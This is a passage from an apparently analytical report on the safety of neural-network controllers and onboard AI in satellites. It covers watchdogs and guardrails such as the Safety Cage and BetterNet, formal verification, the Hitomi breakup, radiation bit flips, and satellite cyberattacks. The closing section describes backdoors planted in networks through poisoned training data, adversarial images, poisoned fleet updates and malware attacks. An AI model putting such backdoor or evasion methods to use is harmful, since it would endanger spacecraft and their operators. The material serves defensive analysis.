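A separate program called the Safety Cage monitored LeLaR by comparing telemetry with limits that operators could change by telecommand. Each experiment could last no more than 15 minutes, partly to save power. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the Safety Cage would switch off the controller and leave the satellite idle. After a set time the wheels would lose power too, and operators would have to reset the system before another experiment.

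The rotation limit protected InnoCube's flexible antennas, radio contact and solar power. Other limits capped the wheels' speed and acceleration. Wheel speed matters even during a shutdown, because a slowing wheel passes its momentum to the satellite and turns it. Judging by the team's inertia figures, the wheels could still turn a motionless InnoCube at about 12 degrees per second on two axes and about 24 on its long axis under the final speed caps. The speed caps alone therefore did not keep the satellite below 20 degrees per second, so there was good reason to monitor its rotation as well.

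The Safety Cage never had to intervene. This is evidence that LeLaR performed well, but the flights therefore did not test whether the Safety Cage could stop a failing controller in time.

Switching off was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects more power than it uses, even while tumbling. Operators can leave it idle until they understand the problem, so the team did not need a backup controller to point the satellite.

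Many satellites have no such option. One with solar panels on a single side may have to keep them facing the Sun, and one with a narrow-beam antenna can lose contact if it drifts. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues warn that a mistimed control law could make UPMSat-2 rotate, interrupt its communications, keep its panels from charging evenly, and end the mission. If LeLaR flew on a satellite like these, the Safety Cage would need to hand control to a working backup.

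InnoCube was a good choice for a first flight for this reason, but the experience only partly applies to other satellites. Djebko and colleagues say their method could work on larger satellites if engineers change the simulation model. That may be true of the training, but engineers would have to rebuild the safety argument, starting from how the new satellite behaves with its controller off.

### The Air Force CubeSat

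The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, used a network to choose a series of attitudes. Conventional software turned the satellite to each one, whereas LeLaR commands the wheels directly. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

Before the flight, the team corrected the two command errors found in its processor tests. In orbit, the network followed the chosen direction while the Sun was far enough away, then turned the sensor away as the Sun approached.

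The simulations, processor tests and hardware tests all closely matched behaviour in flight. The attitude error was usually below 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after a big turn. InnoCube showed the same pattern, even though its network performed a different task and its simulation modelled timing much less accurately. An error of 5 degrees is small against requirements of 30 and 45 degrees, but it would be far too large for a satellite that has to aim a narrow laser beam.

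However, the team ran the comparison simulations after the flight, starting them from the satellite's actual attitude and rotation, as did the Würzburg team. These comparisons show that a simulator can reproduce a flight when engineers know how it began, but not that anyone could have predicted it. Hobbs and colleagues consider exact prediction nearly impossible because the starting conditions are unknown days or weeks beforehand. They recommend using ground tests to predict trends and a range of likely performance. A stronger test would be to publish that range before the flight and then check whether the satellite's performance stays within it.

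The satellite also carried a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model of the network's performance. Its developers ran the network in simulation and recorded the activity of its internal nodes and whether it met its two requirements. BetterNet learned which patterns of activity tended to precede failure, and could use them in flight to estimate the network's chance of success. A separate score showed whether the situation resembled the simulations used to build the model.

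BetterNet's estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes of warning before the satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The second score stayed low throughout, correctly suggesting that the situation was familiar.

This was a fairly easy test. The satellite stopped meeting the requirement because the network was steering the sensor away from the Sun, as it should. Once the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the chosen direction, no attitude can satisfy both requirements. Engineers can calculate the Sun's position years in advance, so a simple program could have given the same warning. The result shows that BetterNet's estimates carried over from simulation to a real flight, but not that the watchdog can detect a malfunctioning network. One event is also too few to estimate how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm.

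According to AFRL (2026), BetterNet and the guardrails both ran in shadow mode, so neither could take control. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results out of their paper, so readers cannot tell whether the guardrails would have intervened or whether intervening would have been right.

### Hivemind's 189 commands

A commercial test in 2026 gave AI software a wider range of tasks. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, announced on 24 August that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite owned by NOVI Space. Hivemind planned for a group of six satellites, five of them simulated. It balanced picture-taking against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Software from another company, Sedaro, checked Hivemind's commands by using a model of the satellite to predict their effects.

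Over 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and Sedaro's software had approved. In a second experiment, Sedaro's software reportedly raised the satellite's rate of starting contact through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points.

These are the companies' own claims. The announcement does not report how many commands the checking software rejected, what the approved ones did or how many achieved their purpose. Zero rejections would provide little evidence of whether the check works, while hundreds would make Hivemind look much less reliable. The five virtual satellites could test the planning, but faults such as sticking wheels or misread telemetry would occur only if someone had programmed them in.

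### What a proof can establish

Unlike testing, formal verification tries to cover every situation within stated limits. For a neural network that controls a moving object, engineers usually calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the object could get into from a given range of starting states. If none of these states is unsafe, the controller is safe for that whole range. Engineers can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains.

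As an invented example, suppose that a satellite is between 24 and 26 metres from a dock and approaching at between 0.10 and 0.14 metres per second. These two ranges form a box of possible states. A neural network controls the thrusters and issues a new command every second. The satellite must obey a speed limit like the one in a common docking benchmark, with d as the distance in metres:

v_max = 0.2 + 0.002054 × d metres per second

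A verification tool first looks for the strongest and weakest commands the network could give anywhere in the box. Suppose it proves that the command always changes the closing speed by between −0.002 and +0.001 metres per second over the next second. The tool then calculates that, after one second, the distance must be between 23.86 and 25.90 metres and the closing speed between 0.098 and 0.141 metres per second. The closing-speed limit at 23.86 metres is about 0.249 metres per second, so every state in the new box is safe. The tool then repeats the calculation from the new box.

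The example handles the network and the satellite's motion separately. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) does the same so that engineers can use any tool that bounds a network's output. A real proof must also cover the time between commands. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) does this for docking by dividing each second into shorter segments and bounding all the motion within each one.

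The boxes usually grow with every step because each one has to contain the worst combination of distance, speed and command, even if that combination could never happen. If the bounds in the example stayed the same, the box would reach the speed limit after about 80 seconds, but the satellite would need nearly three minutes to arrive. The proof would then fail even if the real network always slowed down in time. *POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore allows for four results: the tool proves the property, disproves it, can do neither because the calculated set is too large, or breaks down before finishing.

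Engineers can get tighter bounds by splitting the starting box into smaller ones, but the number of boxes rises quickly with the number of quantities. Cutting each range into ten gives 100 boxes for the two quantities in the example. Docking in two dimensions has four quantities and needs 10,000 boxes, while attitude control has at least six and needs at least a million. To make larger cases manageable, *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound, which divides a problem into parts and discards those already settled.

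Its spacecraft benchmarks include docking with four quantities and attitude control with six, three for orientation and three for rotation. Six is the most in any spacecraft problem in these verification studies, although *Closing the Loop* also includes a drone with twelve. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) addresses docking problems with more than six quantities, but if a neural network approximates the reachable set, engineers must also bound the network's error before they can call the result a proof.

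LeLaR would be harder to verify than the six-quantity benchmark. A model of InnoCube needs at least three more quantities for its wheel speeds, and the network also uses magnetic readings and data from a second earlier. With nine quantities, dividing each range into ten would produce a billion boxes. Djebko and colleagues name formal verification as a subject for further research.

Giving the network less to do also makes the problem smaller. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies docking where a conventional controller steers the satellite and a neural network adds a correction. It calculates how strongly a disturbance in thrust can affect the satellite's motion. This can show that small disturbances have limited effects, which is a useful result but a narrower one than proving that the satellite never hits anything.

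Even a complete proof applies only to the satellite its equations describe. A proof for InnoCube that assumed its wheels respond at once would not have covered a wheel that ignored commands for 20 seconds. Engineers could include such a delay if they knew it was possible, but the reachable set would become larger and the proof harder. Tests on real hardware are therefore better than proofs for finding where the model is wrong, though proofs are better for finding rare failures within a known model.

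### Retraining a controller after launch

Operators may want to retrain a network when flight data shows that the simulator was wrong or when a part wears out. Uploading a new version can be easy. LeLaR's network fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes, and InnoCube can store several versions and switch between them by telecommand.

Like any software update, a retrained network needs new tests, because the old network's flight record may not apply to it. LeLaR's first success on 30 October and its turns in December, for example, came from two different versions. Any formal proof has to be repeated for the new network. A watchdog like BetterNet also needs checking, because it relies on patterns inside the old network that retraining may have changed.

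Hobbs and colleagues expect retraining to go through roughly three phases. Now, engineers train a network on the ground and test it before sending it up. Next, they may keep training it on the ground with new flight data and send periodic updates. Eventually, a satellite may train its own network on board, which would leave less opportunity to test it before use. Safety would then depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails. Hobbs and colleagues say that verifying continuous learning in orbit will require additional techniques.

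A satellite that trains a new network on board could send it to the ground for the usual tests and keep flying with the old one in the meantime. Even at 9,600 bits per second, a file the size of LeLaR's would take only about a minute and a half to send. The new network could also run in shadow mode until operators approved it.

This works well for gradual improvements but is less useful after a sudden failure, when the old network may no longer be able to control the satellite and there may be no time to test a new one. Onboard learning would be most valuable then, but would also have the least evidence behind it. For now, a satellite that can safely wait should enter safe mode while engineers retrain the network on the ground, and one that can't wait needs a backup controller that engineers tested before launch.

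## Whether a satellite can rely on its own sensors, memory and estimates

A controller that passes every test can still wreck a satellite if it receives a false position or if radiation changes one of its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Operators therefore need to know how often the satellite's data will be wrong without warning, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

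### How navigation engineers measure integrity

The usual measures come from civil aviation. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in an online encyclopedia hosted by the European Space Agency, defines them as follows:

- The alert limit is the largest error the user can tolerate without a warning.
- The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error passing that limit and the warning.
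- The integrity risk is the probability, at any moment, that the error exceeds the alert limit.
- The protection level is a limit on the likely error, which the system calculates because nobody knows the true error in flight. The chance that the true error exceeds it must be no greater than the integrity risk the user accepts.

If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system must flag itself as unavailable. An error larger than the protection level but within the alert limit is misleading information. An error that exceeds the alert limit while the system is still flagged as available is hazardously misleading information.

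Suppose a satellite is approaching another one. Its position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, so 95% of them are below 10 metres. The operators set an alert limit of 50 metres and accept a 1-in-10-million risk of exceeding it. The protection level is about 27 metres, so the approach can continue. If poor reception raised the standard deviation to 12 metres, the protection level would be 64 metres and the satellite would have to stop the approach, even though the true error was probably below 12 metres.

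Now suppose that one estimate in 1,000 is wrong by 500 metres because of a fault in the receiver. The average error rises only from 4.0 to 4.5 metres, and 95% of the errors are still below 10 metres, so the receiver is as accurate as before by the usual measure. But the risk of an error above 50 metres is now 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times what the operators accept. If the software calculates the protection level only from ordinary errors, the level stays at 27 metres and the satellite continues its approach.

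The faster the satellite moves, the sooner the warning must come. At half a metre per second, it moves 5 metres in ten seconds and 150 metres in five minutes, so a warning at the next ground pass would come too late to be useful.

Testing alone can't establish such a low risk, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million independent estimates without a large error. Engineers instead list the faults that could cause a large error and add independent measurements to detect them. For example, a receiver needs signals from four navigation satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can detect that the signals disagree, and a sixth can help it identify the faulty one.

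### How Hitomi broke up

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray telescope, on 17 February 2016. The telescope broke up on 26 March, although its gyroscopes were probably working and its star tracker was giving the correct attitude. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened.

Like InnoCube, Hitomi tracked its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings, so any constant error in them, called a bias, accumulated. A Kalman filter, a program that combines predictions with measurements, estimated this bias by comparing the calculated attitude with the star tracker's readings. After each turn, the software restarted the filter with a high gain so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observation. The bias estimate jumped briefly until star-tracker readings brought it back down.

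Hitomi finished a turn at about 03:22 Japanese time, out of contact with its main ground station. At about 04:10 the star tracker locked on to the stars, then lost them, probably because too few were bright enough for its default settings, which JAXA had not finished tuning. The bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was nearly motionless. A second star tracker was on board, but operators had not yet started using the two together. If it had been tracking a different part of the sky, the estimate should have returned to normal.

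The star tracker recovered within about four minutes. By then the false rotation had added about 1.4 degrees of error to the software's estimate, and the software rejected any star-tracker reading more than one degree from that estimate. This rule, intended to filter out occasional bad readings, now excluded every correct one. A time limit on rejections would have prevented this. Engineers had considered automating the response to repeated rejections but left it to operators, who did not receive clear instructions.

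The reaction wheels turned the satellite at about 22 degrees per hour to cancel the false rotation, slowly moving its solar panels away from the Sun. Hitomi had a Sun sensor, but its fault protection judged the Sun's direction from the same false attitude estimate. The designers had left the sensor out of that decision because its field of view was narrow and they did not want needless switches to safe mode. They had also rejected a trigger at 41 degrees from the Sun. Extrapolating back from the last measured angle, 123 degrees, suggests that the satellite would have passed 41 degrees at roughly 06:15, more than four hours before it broke up. According to JAXA, a timely switch to the backup attitude computer would have reset the bias estimate.

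People could also have caught the error. Telemetry from passes at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 showed the wrong attitude, but nobody assessed it in time. JAXA had planned those passes over foreign stations only to measure the satellite's distance.

Meanwhile, momentum kept building up in the wheels. Magnetic coils normally removed it, but they needed a correct attitude estimate to push in the right direction. Shortly after the last pass, the wheels probably reached their limit, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

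The thruster settings were wrong. Operators had changed them on 28 February because a newly extended boom had altered the satellite's balance. One software tool produced six negative values that a person had to make positive before entering them into a second tool. That person had never done this task before and had no manual. Nobody tested the settings in a simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the test had been skipped. When investigators later simulated the same settings, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster, so a simulation before the upload would have exposed the mistake.

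The boom could withstand a spin of about 90 degrees per second on its weakest axes, and the solar panels about 150. The boom and both panels probably broke off at around 10:37. An onboard rule that stopped the thrusters when their firing increased the spin might still have saved the satellite.

Like DART, Hitomi ran on fixed rules, and a neural network or guardrail that relied on the same false estimate would probably have done no better. The loss shows that safe mode is a safe fallback only if someone has tested it with the current settings. JAXA later told its other projects not to let software reject a star tracker for long periods, and to use independent evidence, such as Sun sensor readings or the power from the solar panels, to decide when to enter safe mode.

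### What a flipped bit does to a neural network

A satellite with perfect sensors can still get a wrong answer if a single-event upset changes its network. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the highest exponent bit, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Almost any input multiplied by this weight will be far larger than the other terms in the calculation, so a controller may command full thrust or fail to produce a valid number.

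Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight by only 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit would give −0.5, which looks like an ordinary weight but reverses the weight's effect on the result.

Many onboard neural networks store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. If 64 represents a weight of 0.5, flipping the top bit changes it to −64, or −0.5. A single flip can't make a weight extremely large, as it can with floating-point numbers, but fewer of the bits are harmless.

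How often upsets occur depends on the orbit, the chip and the size of the network. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about five upsets per 10 billion bits per day in low orbit. At that rate, a 105-kilobyte file like LeLaR's would have one upset about every six and a half years, and one that hits the highest exponent bit of a weight about every 200 years. Eight gigabytes of memory, which a satellite might need for a large vision model, would have about 32 a day. During an extreme solar event in geostationary orbit, the rate can reach one upset per 100 bits per day, or about 8,400 a day in the 105-kilobyte file.

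These estimates cover only stored bits. A particle can also disturb a calculation in progress, which often corrupts more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, a chip commonly used for AI. Single-bit changes were a minority of the resulting bit errors.

### Particle beams and injected faults

Engineers study these errors by putting a chip in a particle beam or by deliberately changing bits in a simulation. Beam tests are more realistic, but simulations show more about how an error spreads through the chip, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains.

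Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, tested a commercial board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip under a proton beam. The board ran ResNet-20, an image classifier, on ten pictures in random order. The work stopped seven times, about once for every 6 billion protons per square centimetre, and operators had to restart a program, reboot or reset the board, or cut its power.

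The board twice kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer case, it classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of them showed a bird. The answers came at normal speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings looked normal. The error ended only when the chip reloaded its configuration on schedule, so nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted.

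A timer that restarts a frozen computer would have missed this failure, because the computer had not frozen. Running a test image with a known answer every few seconds would probably have exposed it. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the output and using a recovery procedure that resets every part of the system where an error could persist. All nine failures occurred with a wider beam that also hit the board's memory, but the team could not establish that the memory was responsible.

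*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiation test of Trillium, a large processor that Google built for its data centres. Exposure to 67 MeV protons caused about one silent error for every 17 rad of radiation dose. Google expects a heavily shielded chip in low orbit to receive 150 rad a year, which implies about nine silent errors. If the chip produced one answer per second, roughly one in 3 million would be wrong.

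They consider this rate probably acceptable for running a trained model. That is reasonable for sorting pictures but not for starting engine burns. Lasting damage looked less worrying. The memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the expected five-year dose, and no permanent failure attributable to accumulated radiation occurred up to 15,000 rad.

There is less evidence from orbit. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft with a commercial NVIDIA Jetson computer. Scans of every stored file after six and twelve months found no corruption. This is encouraging for stored files, but the scans didn't measure errors in working memory or calculations, and the drive had been switched on for only about 45 hours in the year.

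### What protection costs and misses

Operators can buy radiation-hardened chips, which resist upsets better, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes them as expensive, slower and several generations behind ordinary chips. Some ordinary chips also resist upsets to a useful degree. The flash-based chip in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) ran a neural network throughout a neutron-beam experiment without needing to be reconfigured. For other chips, engineers add protection in the memory, the circuits or the software.

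Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data bits, which lets it locate and reverse a single flipped bit. Scrubbing reads the whole memory at intervals to repair errors before a second flip hits the same group. Triple redundancy runs a calculation three times in parallel and takes the majority answer. Range checks use test runs to find the normal range of values in each layer of a network, then cut off anything outside it, so they would catch 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not −0.5.

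| Protection | Typical cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | About 12% more memory | Several flips in one group; errors in calculation |
| Scrubbing | Time and power for each scan | Wrong data used before the next scan |
| Triple redundancy | At least three times the circuitry | A false input or weight that all three copies share; a faulty voter |
| Range checks | Test runs and a small amount of extra computing | Wrong values within the normal range |

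An important weakness of triple redundancy is that three processors reading the same corrupted weights file will agree on the wrong answer. Barma and colleagues propose detecting this corruption by measuring the network's uncertainty, which they expect it to raise. The proton test can't settle whether they are right, because Memon and colleagues recorded only the winning label and not the scores used to choose it.

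Tedeschi and colleagues designed a chip that duplicates calculations only for critical work. For image processing, two halves of the chip work on different parts of a calculation. For critical work such as a manoeuvre, both halves do the same calculation at slightly different times, and the chip repeats any step on which they disagree. Error-correcting codes protect the link to memory, and the chip has three copies of its control logic.

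In simulations of 100,000 faults per case, 6.5% to 7.6% of faults caused a wrong result in an unprotected chip, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% with protection. The protected mode cut speed by 48%, and the design needed 15% more chip area. Most of the remaining errors came from faults in the protective circuits. Each simulation ran one layer of a network with one fault, so the figures don't measure how often a satellite would make a wrong decision.

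A small controller is much easier to protect than a large vision model. A satellite could store several copies of a 105-kilobyte network, check them every few seconds against a known checksum (a short number calculated from the file), and replace any damaged copy. These checks would not catch errors during a calculation, but the next command would usually correct a single bad command.

### Learned fault detection

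AI can also help a satellite detect its own faults. Fixed limits catch a temperature that would be too high at any time, but they can miss one that is normal in sunlight and abnormal in shadow. *Techniques of Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*, a German Aerospace Center survey by Meß, Dannemann and Greif, gives the example of Venus Express, a European probe. Engineers found rising friction in one of its reaction wheels only by inspecting the data by hand.

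One simple method calculates the minimum, maximum, average and spread of a reading over a period and compares them with earlier periods. Suppose a wheel's motor normally draws 0.20 amperes at a certain speed, and friction adds 0.002 amperes a week. A fixed limit of 0.50 amperes would give no warning for almost three years. A detector that compares the current with its usual value at that speed could detect the trend within months.

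The faults a detector misses depend on how it was trained. If it was trained on labelled examples of faults, it may miss kinds of fault absent from those examples. If it was trained on unlabelled data and flags whatever is rare, it may classify a frequent fault as normal. Training only on healthy data avoids both problems, if engineers can be sure the data contain no faults.

False alarms are a serious obstacle to giving such a detector authority to act. A satellite that checks 1,000 readings every minute makes 1.44 million checks a day. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, there will be more than one false alarm a day. If a real fault occurs once every 100 days, there will be about 144 false alarms for each real fault. A satellite that entered safe mode at every alarm would spend most of its time there.

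Meß and colleagues point out that a detector that has learned only from data can't diagnose a fault or choose a remedy. It might report that a wheel is behaving oddly, but not whether the cause is friction or a faulty current sensor. The safest first use is therefore to have it save detailed data and warn operators, while tested rules decide whether to switch to a backup unit or enter safe mode. This slows the response, but faults that develop slowly, such as rising friction, usually leave operators time to investigate.

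A learned controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it. If a wheel loses 30% of its torque, a network trained to handle such variation may command more torque and keep the satellite on target. FDIR that monitors only the pointing error will not detect the fault until the wheel fails completely. LeLaR briefly masked a fault this way when InnoCube's wheels stopped responding, and conventional feedback can do the same. Engineers can detect such faults by comparing each wheel's response with its command, regardless of the pointing error.

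Detectors that keep learning in orbit can hide faults too. A detector that updates its baseline every week may come to treat rising friction as normal instead of reporting it. Operators can compare it with an unchanged copy kept from the start of the mission.

### The evidence that onboard AI throws away

Finding a hidden fault often requires old data, and onboard AI can reduce how much of it is kept. An image classifier that deletes cloudy pictures saves radio time, but it also deletes the clear pictures it mistakes for cloudy ones, which are evidence of its errors. If it deletes 600 of every 1,000 pictures and 30 of those were clear, scientists can count the cloudy pictures among the 400 they receive, but they can't tell how many clear ones were deleted.

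Sending down a random 1% of the pictures the satellite would have deleted solves much of this problem, and adds only six pictures to every 400 it already sends. After the satellite has taken 50,000 pictures, operators will have a sample of 300. If none of them was wrongly marked for deletion, the rate of wrong deletions is probably below 1%. If the true rate is 5%, operators should find about 15 mistakes.

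Accident investigators need the sensor readings, the network's inputs and outputs, the version of its weights and any command that a guardrail changed. ECSS distinguishes between satellites that store only essential data when they lose contact with the ground and satellites that store all mission data. Meß and colleagues consider storing all mission data necessary for autonomous satellites.

For a small controller, this record takes little storage but a long time to send. LeLaR's 42 inputs and outputs a second, at four bytes each, come to 14.5 megabytes a day, which would take about 20 ten-minute passes to send at 9,600 bits per second. Sending only the ten minutes of data around an unusual event would take less than a minute and a half.

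Operators should collect such records early, because a failing satellite may never send them. JAXA could not play back Hitomi's data recorder, so its investigators reconstructed the crucial minutes after 04:10 from later telemetry and simulations.

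## Whether onboard AI makes a satellite easier to attack

Radiation changes bits at random, but an attacker can choose which number to change and when, and can try again after a failure. Engineers therefore have to work out what access an attacker could get and what the satellite would then do, rather than treat an attack as a fault with a small, known probability.

Onboard AI may give attackers new ways to attack a satellite, such as a picture that misleads a neural network. It may also make existing attacks more damaging, because an attacker gains more by taking over a program that controls thrusters than one that sorts pictures. How much this matters depends partly on how well satellites resist attack without AI.

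### Four routes to a satellite

The ground segment runs mostly on ordinary computers, and an attacker who takes over the right one can send telecommands under the operator's credentials. Many operators share ground systems to save money. *Guardians of the Galaxy*, a report by Abbasi, Falco and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of 40 specialists, includes an ESA speaker's warning that this sharing makes the systems harder to protect. An AI agent in a control room would be one more program for an attacker to deceive.

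The radio link lets an attacker bypass the control room. A working ground station can cost less than $10,000, and several companies rent them out. The attacker can jam the operator's signals, or send false telecommands if the satellite doesn't check who sent them. Thummala, Rice and Falco point out in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* that the opportunity to attack changes with the orbit. On one pass only the operator's antenna may be in range, and on the next a hostile one may be too.

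An attacker can get in through onboard software if it contains a flaw that lets them run other code, or if the satellite accepts programs from outside customers. An attacker can also use the supply chain, by tampering with a component, a software library or a trained network before launch.

All four can let an attacker put commands on the satellite's internal network, and the bus may then carry them out like any others. The attacker could turn the solar panels away from the Sun until the battery runs flat, or fire a thruster. Some effects would be hard to notice. Thummala, Rice and Falco note that the drift from a tiny unauthorised burn can resemble the effects of air drag.

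### What the KA-SAT attack reached

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers cut off KA-SAT satellite broadband for several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the attack to a badly configured remote-access device on the ground. Through it the attackers reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. They sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote part of their memory, so the modems could no longer connect. The largest group of modems dropped off the network in about 45 minutes.

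The satellite kept working. Viasat, which owns it, found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite or its supporting ground equipment. A factory reset could repair the modems, but the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. *Defending KA-SAT*, a later talk by Viasat officers Saunders and Colaluca, describes malware on the modems and several separate attacks on the network.

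KA-SAT therefore shows how much damage an attacker can do from the ground segment, although nobody hijacked the spacecraft. It also shows the weakness of checking only where a command comes from, because these commands came from the real management system. The attack's speed matters too, because an attacker who left timed commands on a satellite in low orbit could do a lot of harm before the operator's next pass.

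### The exercise on OPS-SAT

A year later, ESA let a team from the aerospace and defence company Thales attack one of its satellites in orbit. The satellite, OPS-SAT, was a small test satellite on which outside groups could try out software. According to ESA (2023), the team uploaded a program that looked harmless but contained a weakness, and later used that weakness to move from the area set aside for experiments into the software that controlled the satellite.

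Four Thales researchers replaced a picture from the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its intended direction. Thales says they could also mask chosen areas in the satellite's pictures and hide their actions from ESA. ESA kept its own access throughout and afterwards restored the satellite to a safe state.

The exercise is good evidence that an attacker with ordinary access to a payload can go on to move the spacecraft. It is weaker evidence of how often an uninvited attacker would succeed, because the team had inside information about OPS-SAT and practised on a copy of it on the ground. ESA also stresses that outside teams can't run software on any of its other satellites, but they can on some commercial ones, such as Loft Orbital's, which host programs for JPL.

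### Flaws in three satellites

In 2023, security researchers published a study of the onboard software of three satellites: OPS-SAT, Estonia's ESTCube-1, and Flying Laptop, which the University of Stuttgart developed with Airbus. They found 13 vulnerabilities, including some in each satellite. Anyone with suitable equipment could send telecommands to two of the satellites through an onboard radio. The third encrypted its telecommands but did not authenticate them. In ground tests of two satellites' software, the researchers ran their own code on the main computer, which would have given them full control.

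Some of the flaws were in shared code, including one in a file-storage library that about 75 spacecraft use. On OPS-SAT, an attacker could not reach that flaw by radio, so an attacker could not necessarily take over every spacecraft that uses the library.

The researchers also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who answered questions about 17 satellites. Nine of the satellites had some measure to keep outsiders from taking control and three had none. For the other five, the respondents didn't know or wouldn't say. Five of the nine protected satellites relied at least partly on keeping their communication protocol obscure.

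The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers needed owners who would hand over their code, and all three satellites were experimental or university projects. ESTCube-1 had been out of service since 2015. Large commercial and military satellites may be much better protected. But the results suggest that some small satellites, which are also the cheapest for trying out AI, lack basic precautions. *Unencrypted Flying Objects* (McAmis, Haas and colleagues, 2025) studied university teams for this reason, and notes that such teams often have small budgets and may not consider security.

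Attackers are at least looking for satellites. Abbasi and colleagues describe HoneySat, a convincing imitation of a small satellite that researchers left on the internet for several months. Real attackers interacted with it, though this doesn't show that they could have controlled an actual satellite.

### What AI adds

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker who can already send telecommands would probably replace or delete a neural network instead of subtly misleading it. Onboard AI matters more to an attacker without that access. The table lists the main possibilities and the strongest evidence for each.

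| Attack | What the attacker needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading images | A way to change what the network receives | Laboratory |
| Poisoned training data | Access to data used in training or retraining | Shown for other AI models, argued for satellites |
| Altered network or update | Access to the ground segment or the satellite's storage | Simulation |
| False sensor readings | A transmitter near enough, or a compromised part on board | Simulation |
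| Provoked responses | Knowledge of what triggers them | Argued |

**Misleading images.** A neural network that processes images adds up thousands of small contributions. Suppose a simple one multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If every pixel changes by one step of brightness in a random direction, the total typically changes by about 1. If an attacker instead brightens the pixels with positive weights by one step and darkens the others by one step, the total changes by 100, although a person would see no difference. Testing a network with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict how it will respond to a deliberate change.

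The most dangerous target is probably a network that estimates another spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images, because a wrong estimate during an approach could cause a collision. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) reports that small deliberate changes to the images had a significant effect on such a network. However, the changes were digital, and the paper does not establish how an attacker could produce them physically. An attacker might paint a pattern on the object the satellite is approaching, but the pattern would have to work as the light, distance and angle changed.

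**Poisoned training data.** An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding training examples that teach it to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Tests on ordinary data won't reveal the backdoor, because the trigger is absent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI systems, cites studies in which backdoors survived later training and carried over to new tasks. A satellite team that starts from a downloaded network could therefore inherit one.

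Operations engineers at ESA's control centre consider poisoning one of the main real security threats to AI models that analyse satellite telemetry, according to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). The engineers have to retrain these models as a satellite ages and its mission changes, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the training data. Poisoned data is also harder to recognise because an ageing satellite produces unusual data even without an attack. ESA ran a public competition on the problem, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026).

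Training shared between satellites would give attackers another way in. Suppose 40 satellites each propose a change to one weight and the fleet adopts the average. If 39 propose 0.01 and a hijacked one proposes −10, the average is about −0.24, so a single satellite has reversed the direction of the change. Using the median instead would give 0.01, but it would also ignore a satellite with an unusual but genuine observation, and it fails if the attacker controls more than half the fleet. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) notes that a satellite that has been out of contact may send an old update that looks hostile.

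Thummala, Sharma and colleagues used malware to attack AI models in a simulation with NASA's flight software. They trained a small model to predict changes in a landing rocket's velocity, then used malware to raise its learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training. The corrections overshot, and the average squared error rose from about zero to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵. In a second test, malware added random noise to footage from NASA's Perseverance Mars landing, and a network that looked for craters in the footage stopped finding them.

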